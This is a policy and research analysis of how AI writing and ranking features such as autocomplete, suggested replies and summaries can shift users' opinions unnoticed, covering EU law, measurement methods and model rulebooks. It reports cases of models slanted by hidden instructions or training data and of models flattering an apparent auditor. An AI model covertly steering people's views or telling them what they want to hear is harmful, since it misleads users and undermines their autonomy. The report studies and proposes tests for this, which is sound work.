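Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies only if every condition is met, with a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain each condition. They do not bind the courts, but regulators are likely to follow them. The Commission wants the ban read narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

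Suppose one company gives its autocomplete a hidden instruction to favour one side of the death penalty debate, and another company's model picked up the same slant from its training data. Both have put an AI system on the market, so the first legal requirement open to dispute is the technique.

The ban covers subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness. The European Commission says that people remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions and opinions, which is a fair description of latent persuasion. But most of its examples are things nobody consciously perceives, such as images flashed for an instant or speech masked by other sounds, whereas anyone can read a suggestion in grey text. Its example of "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to some content so that people miss other content, comes closer. A regulator could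 argue that one-sided suggestions do this to the other side's arguments, though a court might well decide that a sentence in plain view is not subliminal.

The hidden instruction fits more easily under "purposefully manipulative" techniques, which are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. The slant from training data is harder to classify. The European Commission says that no human has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully", because a system can learn manipulative techniques from its data. But it makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is likely. An unplanned slant seems incidental, though less so once the company has measured it and left it in place.

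A notice to users would not necessarily protect either company. The ban also covers techniques that people know about but cannot resist, so it is broader than definitions of manipulation that require hidden influence. In the Cornell experiments, warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions. The Commission counts transparency among the precautions a company should take, but a warning shown not to work would be a weak defence.

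The ban also covers deceptive techniques, which present false or misleading information. Every suggestion about the death penalty could be true, so a claim of deception would have to rest on what the autocomplete left out. Consumer law, which the European Commission recommends as a guide, gives that claim some support. The EU's Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead, depending on how a company presents it.

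The technique must also materially distort behaviour. This means that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The system only has to be likely to have this effect, whether or not anyone intends it. The Commission counts effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, which strengthens the case against autocomplete. It also says that an informed decision requires understanding how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour, and few people who use autocomplete understand this.

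But the impairment has to be substantial, and regulators normally judge it by the effect on an average person in the affected group. In the 2023 experiment, opinions shifted only slightly on average, but perhaps one person in ten answered the survey differently. It is unclear how a court would treat an influence that changes only a few people's minds. A survey answer also may not count as a decision. Publishing a post that argues for one side would more clearly count as one, and the measured effect on posts was much larger.

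The case most clearly fails the harm requirement. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and says that wider harm to society may add to these. A changed opinion on the death penalty is none of the four. The Commission treats scale as relevant, but it also says that the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". Unnoticed influence like autocomplete's is typically slight for each person and large only in total, so this requirement excludes most of it.

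Slanted information about health or money could meet the harm condition. Xu and colleagues tested search summaries that mentioned only the benefits of raw milk, which can cause serious infections. If a company had instructed its model to write such summaries, and people fell ill from drinking the milk, the case might meet all the conditions. A regulator would still have to show that the summary was likely to change what people drank, and in the experiment the summaries about benefits had no clear effect on intentions.

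Nobody has tested these arguments in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted in early 2026 that no regulator had yet announced action under the Article 5 bans.

### Telling people about AI and marking its output

Article 50 is mainly about whether people know that AI is involved, and it does not require companies to disclose a slant. In a European Commission press release (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the guidelines on Article 50 would help "citizens know when they are interacting with AI".

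The first duty, in Article 50(1), requires companies that make AI systems for direct interaction with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A customer service chatbot, for example, must disclose that it is an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) exclude autocomplete, recommender systems and spam filters from this duty.

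The European Commission says that an AI can start the interaction, so a feature can qualify even if nobody asked for it, but there must be a two-way exchange of a "genuine conversational or responsive character". Autocomplete arguably has something like this, since it responds to what the writer types and the writer responds by accepting the suggestion or typing on. Whether such features qualify makes little difference, though, because most writers would learn nothing new from a "this is AI" notice.

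A notice would tell recipients of suggested replies more, but they don't get one either. The duty does not apply when a person passes on what an AI wrote, as when customer service staff use an AI tool to help answer customers. Where a product mixes AI and human answers, the Commission expects a human to have "properly reviewed" any AI answer that goes out without a notice. Tapping a suggested reply in Teams, which sends it immediately, involves very little review. This hardly matters for "Sounds good", but it could if one tap sent a long draft.

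Article 50(2) requires companies to put a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or a tag in the file's data, on the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate or manipulate. Companies must also provide a way to detect the mark, which readers don't see unless they check. The law exempts systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" and those that do not substantially alter the user's input.

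According to the European Commission, translations, single suggested words and standard editing need no mark. Standard editing includes correcting grammar and polishing style slightly, but not generating new content. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change style, structure and meaning. The Commission does not say how the marking duty applies to longer autocomplete suggestions, but the 24-word arguments in the Cornell experiments were new content by any ordinary reading. A company could object that a reliable watermark is not technically feasible in so short a text, and the law takes feasibility into account.

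| Feature | Must people be told it is AI? | Must the output carry a machine-readable mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Yes, unless obvious | Yes |
| Autocomplete | No | Not for single words; probably for whole sentences |
| Suggested reply | Not the recipient | Probably, unless it is only a word or so |
| Proofreading button | Probably not | No, if the meaning stays the same |
| Rewriting button | Depends on whether it works as an exchange | Yes, if the meaning or style changes materially |
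| Automatic summary | Depends on whether the reader can respond to it | Yes |
| Feed ranking | No | No |

The editing exception depends on what the software does to the text, not on what the feature is called. Abdulhai and colleagues found that commercial models changed the meaning of student essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. Those edits would not qualify for the exception. A company that wants to rely on it therefore has a legal reason to measure how often its edits change the meaning, and it could use the same measurements to find a slant. But the mark would show only that AI had altered the text. A post that the software had changed from opposing gun control to supporting it would carry the same mark as one it had only made livelier.

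The law requires visible labels less often. Under Article 50(4), organisations and professionals must label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission gives the example of a newspaper website that shows an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user needs no label, because nobody has published it. The same reasoning would probably exempt a summary on a phone's lock screen, although the phone's owner, unlike the chatbot's user, did not ask for it.

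Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

The DSA regulates feeds more than the AI Act does, but it regulates writing tools less. The DSA's rules on interfaces and ranking apply to online platforms, which store what users post and show it to the public. Email and private messaging services are not online platforms, so these rules do not cover suggestions in Gmail.

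Article 25 forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike the ban in the AI Act, it doesn't require significant harm. It could in principle cover an edit button that changes people's opinions without their knowledge. But the law's own examples, such as making it harder to cancel than to sign up, concern choices about the service. The article also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. Applying the article to the political content of a suggestion would be new.

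In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. One of the breaches, under Article 25, was X's blue checkmark, which looked like proof of identity although anyone could buy it. A similar argument, though a much less clear-cut one, could apply to a label such as "For You" if it led users to believe something false about how the platform had chosen the posts they see.

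Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing those parameters. The European Commission describes this duty as complementary to Article 50, since ranking systems do not normally interact with users directly. The requirement is modest, because users can't learn from the parameters alone how the ranking changes what they see.

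Article 38 also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. It does not make that version the default, and most people keep the default. A platform's design can weaken the right further. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice and make the option easier to find. The judge treated the reset as a manipulative design under Article 25, though the ruling was interim and Meta said it would appeal. The case is the clearest example so far of European law addressing how a default influences what people read.

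The broadest duties are in Articles 34 and 35, and apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers the data they need to detect slants that individual users can't see. The Commission fined X partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

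### Whether slanted editing is legal

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that AI features that edit or explain posts in a biased way are "problematic" but "still legal" in the EU. The AI Act requires companies to document how they test general-purpose models, but it is unclear whether they have to test for slanted edits. Makers of the most powerful models must also reduce systemic risks, but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a biased edit is serious enough to qualify as one. The Act's high-risk rules cover systems intended to influence votes, and an edit button is not intended to do that. On the Digital Services Act, they think such features could harm civic discourse, but that nobody has yet established the causal link and judges might not accept it.

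Tsirtsis and colleagues wrongly describe the AI Act as "not yet in force". It has been in force since August 2024, and Articles 5 and 50 now apply. The paper does not discuss the ban on manipulation, and it mentions the marking duty only in a footnote, although that duty covers rewrites that change a post's meaning. Such an edit can therefore be illegal if it is unmarked, whichever view it favours. The paper's conclusion about the high-risk rules is, if anything, too mild, because those rules will not apply to anyone before December 2027.

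None of these corrections makes the slant itself unlawful. The ban on manipulation would rarely apply, because individuals would rarely suffer significant harm. A company can also comply with the marking duty without removing the slant.

The best argument against their conclusion comes from the DSA. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so a company cannot wait for proof that its feature has changed an election. The article lists effects on civic discourse separately from illegal content and does not require the content to be false. This matters because Tsirtsis and colleagues reason that biased output falls short of disinformation, which has to be false or misleading. Companies must also consider how the design of their algorithms contributes to the risk, and assess new features before launch if they are likely to have a critical impact.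 Controlled experiments have now shown that slanted suggestions change opinions, and an audit has traced a slant on abortion to one line of X's instructions to Grok, so X would struggle to claim that it could not foresee the effect.

On this reading, a very large platform may offer a slanted edit button, but it must look for the slant, record it and take reasonable steps to address it. That seems the better interpretation of Article 34, and it spares officials from deciding what a neutral post about abortion would look like. Its obvious gap is that it doesn't cover the same feature in a word processor or an email program.

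It is also doubtful whether the law will be enforced. Tsirtsis and colleagues point to political pressure against European technology law, and cite a report that every platform had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body for researchers' access to data. The fine against X suggests that the Commission will act on some breaches, but it has not yet fined a platform for failing to assess a slant.

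### The Digital Fairness Act and American chatbot laws

The Digital Fairness Act would update EU consumer law to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission consulted the public on it in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Companies will have no duties under it until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Reaching agreement on the Digital Services Act took almost two years.

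The new law may not cover most of the influence at issue here, because consumer law protects people's decisions as buyers. A shop that softened the complaints in its AI review summaries could be breaking the existing ban on misleading commercial practices, and the new law might make such cases easier to bring. But someone whose view of the death penalty shifts while they write an email isn't making a purchase. Unless the new law goes beyond consumer decisions, political slant will remain a matter for the AI Act and the DSA.

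American states mostly require AI disclosure in conversations. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI if the customer clearly asks. In New York, companion chatbots must tell users they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's own companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. These laws all protect people from mistaking a machine for a person. California's 2019 law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, produced without a person, so it would not cover someone who writes their own posts and lets an AI button change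 what they argue.

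## How influence that users do not notice can be measured

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for harmful effects of their features, but the figures companies usually collect would miss influence that users do not notice. An acceptance rate counts how often people press Tab to accept a suggestion, but in the Cornell autocomplete experiments, opinions shifted even among people who never did. The rate can also overstate influence, because it counts accepted suggestions such as "Kind regards" that do not influence the user in any way that matters.

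Satisfaction surveys depend on people knowing what affects them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 office workers pairs of invented work scenarios and asked in which one they would rather have an AI draft the email. Their choices depended mainly on how much effort the email would take to write, and hardly at all on its urgency. Yet when asked what mattered most, they ranked urgency first. Predictions of their choices were right 57.7% of the time when based on these rankings, 58.9% when every factor was weighted equally, and 61.3% when based on their behaviour.

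Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong, because the average ranks of urgency (2.06) and effort (2.18) were close and there were only 16 scenarios. But other work suggests the same thing. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use AI for 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. According to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot without making it less influential. A survey showing that users have become more wary would therefore not show that they are better protected.

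Lai and colleagues propose that software should learn from which suggestions people accept. This is a sensible way to decide when to offer help, but it would be a poor way to check for slant, because people also accept suggestions they have barely read.

### Six methods and their blind spots

A company could use the following methods in roughly this order.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
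|---|---|---|
| Output test before release | Whether the output leans one way, on many subjects | Whether anyone's opinion changes |
| Randomised trial of opposite slants | Whether slanted output can change opinions | How much the real product changes them |
| Holdout among real users | The effect of the real product in ordinary use | Effects that also reach the people held out |
| Attitude surveys well before and after | Small changes in the same people | The cause, unless there is a control group |
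| Follow-up after removal | Whether the influence outlasts the feature | Whether people would have changed anyway, unless others keep it |
| Actual compared with self-reported influence | Whether people notice | Whether they mind |

In an output test, which needs no users, the tester gives the feature matched inputs and counts how often the results lean each way, as in the drift measure for edited posts. In the audit of Apple's summaries, AI Forensics also used 70,000 scenarios in which it was unclear which profession a pronoun referred to. The model linked the pronoun to one profession 77% of the time, and 67% of those links matched gender stereotypes.

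The test inputs can themselves be slanted. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that the Political Compass Test, the questionnaire researchers most often use to audit models' politics, has 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones. A model that agreed with every statement would therefore look right-wing.

Trials that give two groups assistants with opposite slants, like the 2023 autocomplete experiment, are efficient because the groups' opinions shift in opposite directions. In that experiment, the gap between their opinions was about 0.41 standard deviations, roughly twice the effect of either assistant alone. Because both groups had an assistant, merely having one can't explain the difference. But few products have slants as strong as the ones tested.

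A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users from whom a company withholds a feature so that it can measure the feature's effect. The best-known one is behind the finding that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians even before Elon Musk bought the company. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept 1% of users worldwide on a chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to calculate how much the ranking amplified each party's tweets:

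amplification = (share of ranked users who saw the tweets / share of held-out users who saw them) − 1

In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. But when Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. A company that published only the comparison of individual politicians would have reported no slant.

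The held-out users still saw tweets that users of the ranked feed had shared, so the comparison probably understates the ranking's effect. Twitter also kept changing the ranking, partly in response to this experiment. The study measured what people saw and did not measure whether it changed their beliefs.

Holdouts are harder to run for features that involve two people, such as suggested replies. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers a design in which a conversation gets the feature only if neither person is in the holdout. If 10% of users are held out, the other users also go without the feature in about 10% of their conversations, which dilutes the measured effect.

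Long holdouts can reveal effects that short tests miss. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Companies typically run tests for three days to three months. Facebook once removed some of its quality rules, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

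The experts thought such reversals were rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. But these findings are about how much people use a product, and there is no comparable record for opinions. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, warns that companies often run a holdout for months and still learn nothing from it because they never decided what it was for.

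When a company removes a feature and checks whether users' opinions change, the result is easy to misread, as the feed experiments on X and Facebook showed. If opinions stay the same, either the feature never had an effect or its effect continued after the removal. Only a comparison with people who never had the feature can separate these explanations, so the company needs to set aside a holdout group before launch.

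The last method measures the awareness gap, the difference between how far suggestions moved people's answers and how far people think they moved. It has to compare group averages, because nobody knows what any one person would have thought without the suggestions. If suggestions moved the average answer by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and people estimated on average that they had moved by 0.1, the gap is 0.2. The study of Amazon's summaries asked people what they found helpful, but asking for an estimate on the same scale would give a cleaner comparison.

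Noticing influence does not necessarily protect people from it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who received personalised arguments from an AI reported feeling more influenced, but their rankings still moved. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether people mind being influenced. Participants chose a book, learned which products were sponsored, and could then keep the book or take cash instead. Someone who keeps the book may want it, or may be sticking with what they already have.

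### Tracing where an idea came from

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) measures an AI's contribution to a piece of work by studying the conversation behind it instead of the finished text. A language model splits the conversation into small actions and lists the requirements the work ended up with, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. It then judges whether each action led to a requirement directly, indirectly or not at all. If the user responds to the AI's draft by asking for something new, the AI has influenced that requirement indirectly.

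Across 638 real conversations, the AI accounted for 11% to 26% of the shaping of goals, depending on the task. People mostly set the direction, and the AI contributed more to the details. When ten participants saw an analysis of their own conversations, their estimates of who had contributed what changed by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Ten people are too few to establish how wrong users generally are, and some may have deferred to an official-looking chart.

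The method could work well for autocomplete, because the software can record every suggestion it shows, including those the writer rejects. An analyst could then count the arguments that appeared first in a rejected suggestion and later in the writer's own words. Some writers would have made those arguments anyway, so the analyst would also need to know how often people make them when writing without autocomplete.

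### How many people a test needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gave an easily remembered rule for how many people a trial needs to detect an effect of a given size:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

This gives a trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the effect really is that large. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* explains where the 16 comes from. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors, and a real effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that to be detected 80% of the time. The multiplier is therefore 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, which rounds to 16. For 90% power, it is 21.

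| Effect size (d) | People in each group | Change on a question that splits people 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 50% to 58% |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 50% to 54% |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 50% to 52% |
| 0.027 | about 22,000 | 50% to 51% |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people a study needs to detect it. A small company or a university team can pay 800 people to write for ten minutes. It might be able to pay 12,800 for one short task, but keeping that many in a study for months is much harder. Stray and colleagues, who tested alternative feed rankings, had 17,095 people install their browser extension. Only about 55% of them kept it for at least a week and answered a survey, and the final survey got 3,739 responses.

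They still detected an effect of 0.027, partly by combining all five rankings and partly by surveying people beforehand. Earlier answers account for much of the difference between people, so adjusting for them reduces the noise. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, a trial that makes this adjustment needs 1 − 0.8² = 36% as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would then take about 2,300 people in each group.

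The X experiment was near the limit of what outsiders can do. The two groups that showed an effect had about 600 people each, which by Lehr's rule is enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. The effects on attitudes were smaller, at 0.08 to 0.12. Statistical adjustments made the experiment somewhat more sensitive than the rule implies, but it could easily have missed effects of this size. When a study that could easily have missed an effect does find one, its estimate tends to be too high.

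Measurements of very small effects are also vulnerable to errors that a larger sample would not fix. Gauthier and colleagues lost 22.7% of the participants who had to switch feeds and 20.9% of the others. They checked that this did not drive their results. But if the extra dropouts in such a study held opinions one standard deviation from the average, the result would shift by about 0.02 standard deviations. That hardly matters for an effect of 0.2, but it is about 40% of an effect of 0.05.

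Large companies can run tests on very large numbers of users. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test with about 300,000 users in each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.007. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a seven-week test on 1.3 million users, whose main outcome was how many days a week they searched. Usage logs don't record opinions, so a company would have to survey users to measure them. If 2% of the users in the Microsoft test answered a survey, each group would have 6,000 respondents, just about enough to detect an effect of 0.05.

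Even an effect of 0.05 can matter in a widely used product. If 100 million people were evenly divided on a question, a shift from 50% to 52% would change two million answers. This assumes that everyone uses the feature to write about the subject and that the shift lasts until they are asked the question. Most people seldom write emails about subjects like the death penalty, so the real number would be much lower.

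### A release test for autocomplete

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new autocomplete feature changes users' opinions about the death penalty. It could run the following test, and it should publish the plan before recruiting participants.

1. **Output test.** The company runs the autocomplete on several hundred opening phrases about many contested subjects and corrects any clear slant. The trial then checks a subject on which it is still worried.
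2. **First survey.** Volunteers answer a question about the death penalty, hidden among unrelated ones, two weeks before they write anything.
3. **Groups.** The company randomly assigns 1,700 people to write without suggestions, 1,700 to write with the new autocomplete, and 400 to write with a version that it has deliberately slanted.
4. **Outcome.** Everyone answers the same question after writing. The result is the difference between the first two groups in standard deviations, adjusted for the first survey. A further survey four weeks later checks whether any shift lasts.
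5. **Threshold.** The autocomplete passes only if the trial can rule out a shift of more than 0.1 in either direction, which means that the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie between −0.1 and 0.1.
6. **Stopping rule.** An independent statistician looks at the results once, halfway through, and stops the trial if the shift is larger than 0.2. Otherwise it continues until all 3,800 people have finished. If the autocomplete fails, the company has to change it and test it on new people.

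The threshold reverses the usual burden of proof. Under the ordinary standard, a company could pass by running a tiny trial, since almost no effect is statistically significant with 50 people in each group. *Sample Size Justification* recommends asking which effects a study should be able to reject. Even without the adjustment for the first survey, an autocomplete with no effect has about an 80% chance of passing with 1,700 people in each group. A measured shift of 0.03 would pass, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.09, but a shift of 0.07 would fail, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.13.

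The group given the slanted version shows whether the test can detect influence. Strongly slanted suggestions have previously moved opinions by about 0.2. If they have no effect here, the test was probably too insensitive for a pass to be meaningful. The stopping rule prevents the company from adding people or repeating the trial until it gets the result it wants by chance.

At $5 a person for three short sessions, payments to participants would come to $19,000. Each further subject needs its own trial, because opposite slants on fracking and gun control could cancel out if the company averaged them. The choice of 0.1 is a judgement, and a lenient one for a product with hundreds of millions of users. One writing session also can't measure the effect of a year of suggestions. A product that passes should therefore still have a holdout after launch.

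### The lack of a neutral baseline

A tester needs a baseline to judge whether a feature is slanted. Suppose 60% of an autocomplete's suggestions about a policy favour it, while 70% of the public and 55% of people writing without suggestions do. The suggestions lean towards the policy compared with an even split or unaided writing, but against it compared with public opinion.

Researchers have tried several baselines. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compares results with an even distribution and with polls and election results. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) places each response on a five-point scale between a left-wing and a right-wing text, so what counts as balanced depends on who wrote those two texts. For feeds, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* tests whether posts from one group of a user's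 friends appear as often as posts from the user's friends in general.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) proposes defining a neutral answer as one that people on opposing sides approve of as much as possible and about equally. He tested this definition with 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants. By this measure, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, and Grok's did not. The definition does not assume a single left-right axis, which makes it useful outside the United States. But people can approve of an answer because it is vague, or because it leaves out a fact that both sides dislike. For autocomplete, raters would have to judge a whole batch of suggestions, because the slant is in how often different suggestions appear.

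*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that systems can approximate it. The lack of true neutrality is a bigger problem for output tests than for trials, because a trial with an unaided group measures how far a feature moves people from where they would otherwise have been, without anyone having to decide where they ought to be. The unaided group may have prejudices of its own, so a shift is not automatically bad, but the company still caused it and should be able to explain it.

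### Slants that differ from person to person

A feature that adapts to its users could push liberals further left and conservatives further right, and an average across all users would hide both shifts. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that these audits partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to suit whoever appears to be asking. The paper recommends varying the asker's apparent identity and reporting how much the answers change. For autocomplete, testers could set up accounts with different writing histories, enter the same opening phrases in each, and compare the suggestions.

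Trials would need to report results for each group of users separately, which takes far more people. A trial needs four times as many people to detect a difference of 0.1 between the effects on two halves of the users as it does to detect an average effect of 0.1, or about 6,400 in each group. Few outsiders could afford a trial that large, so they depend most on the company to test the features whose slant is hardest to see.

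### Experimenting on people who do not know

A company that launches a feature for everyone changes what people experience without asking them, just as it would in an experiment they had not agreed to, and it learns less. People in a holdout keep the product they had. Sigerson and colleagues count the loss of a better product as a drawback of a holdout, but the loss is small if the feature only saves typing. A general notice that the company sometimes withholds features for research seems sufficient, without asking each user for consent.

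Only volunteers should see deliberately slanted suggestions, because the experimenter expects these to change people's opinions. Volunteers can agree to take part without learning exactly what will change. For example, in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), the instructions said that participants might or might not notice a difference in their Bluesky feed over eight weeks.

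Researchers usually explain the deception afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues invited their participants back for a debriefing, which 1,469 people completed. It explained the experiment and linked to a nonpartisan overview of the arguments about social media. The debriefing may not have reversed the effect, since telling people afterwards did not help in the later Cornell experiment. This is a good reason to keep such trials small and to avoid subjects on which participants are about to vote.

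Measuring opinions also creates a privacy risk, because a company that surveys its users about the death penalty learns their politics. To avoid this, it could hire an outside survey firm and receive only group averages. Records of rejected suggestions are sensitive too, since they show what someone considered writing. The software could count arguments on the user's device and send only the totals.

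### What outsiders can test and what companies publish

Outsiders can run an experiment without a company's help if users can switch the feature on and off. The X experiment relied on this, and about 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. The same approach should work for Smart Compose, which has an off switch, but not for AI Overviews, which have none. A browser extension could hide the Overviews, though only for people on a computer.

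Output tests need less cooperation from companies. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that AI Forensics reached Apple's model through the interface Apple offers to app developers. Google could allow independent tests of Gmail by offering researchers the same suggestions its users see.

Companies have published a few measurements of this kind. Twitter described its holdout results on its blog in 2021, even though its finding that its ranking favoured the political right was sure to be controversial. Meta helped outside academics measure the effect of its feeds on political attitudes in 2020. The Washington Post took part in a randomised test of AI answers in its search. Facebook's test of removing quality rules is public only because an internal document ended up in an archive. No company appears to have published a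 measurement of how its autocomplete or suggested replies affect users' opinions.

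## Whether the rules for chat assistants should apply unchanged

Companies publish far more about how their models should behave than about how their features influence people. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a long public rulebook, mainly for an assistant that answers requests. Some of those rules also work well for features that users never consciously invoke, but others apply only to a conversation, which these features don't have.

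### What the rulebooks say and cover

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies to the company's "mainline, general-access Claude models", including when they run inside other companies' products. Some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the document. Companies that build on Claude can narrow what it does or give it another name, but Anthropic does not let them make it work against the people using it.

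Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard of honesty than most people set for themselves. Claude should not tell even white lies or create a false impression through true statements, misleading framing or selective emphasis. It may change people's minds with evidence and sound arguments, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. On contested political questions, it should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinions to itself. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, partly because a model that talks to so many people could shift opinion across society.

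OpenAI's Model Spec covers GPT models in ChatGPT and in products that other developers build with them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. The two that matter most here are honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that GPT can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

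OpenAI treats most of the rules in its Model Spec as defaults that developers can change. An earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), encouraged developers to follow OpenAI's transparency principles but did not require them to. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the "red line" principles, including those on transparency, unchanged. A company that put GPT into a phone keyboard could therefore probably give it hidden instructions without telling users, provided it stayed within OpenAI's firmer limits.

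Google's nearest equivalent is a much shorter set of guidelines for the Gemini app. Under these guidelines, Gemini should offer a range of views on political questions unless the user asks for a particular one. The guidelines concern the app, so they don't obviously cover the replies Gemini drafts in Gmail or the summaries in Google Search.

Most ambient features fall outside all of these documents. Meta's ranking models are not GPT or Claude, and Apple runs its own model on its phones. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September, according to Constantin. Even where a rule applies, the model may break it. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

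### Statements in the user's voice

The rule against stating falsehoods applies unchanged to summaries, because the software is making the claims in them. The rule is harder to apply to suggested replies, which the user sends as their own. Suppose a colleague sends a report and the software suggests "Thanks, I've read it and it looks great." The software has no information about whether the user has read the report. The suggestion isn't an assertion, but if the user hasn't read the report and taps without thinking, the colleague receives a falsehood.

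A better rule for suggested replies is that they should not make claims about what the user has done, felt or decided unless the software has evidence for them. "Thanks, I'll take a look" is safer, though it still commits the user to looking.

Anthropic's honesty rules govern sincere claims. They exempt what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or another character, which both sides know don't express Claude's own view. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, also allows these in his own code of honesty. The exemption may not fully cover text that a model offers in the user's voice. A writer who uses autocomplete knows that the words don't express the model's own view, but the person who reads the finished email may not know that a model helped write it.

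A company could answer that the reader isn't misled, because the writer adopted the words by pressing Tab. This is a good answer when the writer has considered the words, but a weaker one when the writer no longer reads suggestions to the end or when a single tap sends the reply.

Factual suggestions are a simpler case. If someone types "The Battle of Hastings took place in" and the grey text wrongly suggests 1067, it doesn't matter much whose assertion it is. The company should test suggested facts for accuracy as it would a chatbot's answers.

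False beliefs that the writer already holds are harder to handle. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August update to the Spec that clarified how a model should handle false premises. In a chat, the model can point out the mistake, but autocomplete can only finish the sentence or suggest nothing. If someone has begun to explain why vaccines cause autism, suggesting nothing is clearly better.

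### Even-handedness when nobody has asked for a view

OpenAI's rule lets GPT take a side when asked. Nobody asks an ambient feature like autocomplete to take a side, so the permission never applies to it. Read literally, the rule is oddly stricter for autocomplete than for chat.

The rule that chat assistants should not take sides on contested questions needs one exception for autocomplete, which should follow a position the writer has already expressed but never supply one. If someone types "The death penalty is barbaric because", a suggestion that argued the other way would be useless to them. But "In my view, the death penalty" doesn't yet express a position, so autocomplete should not add one.

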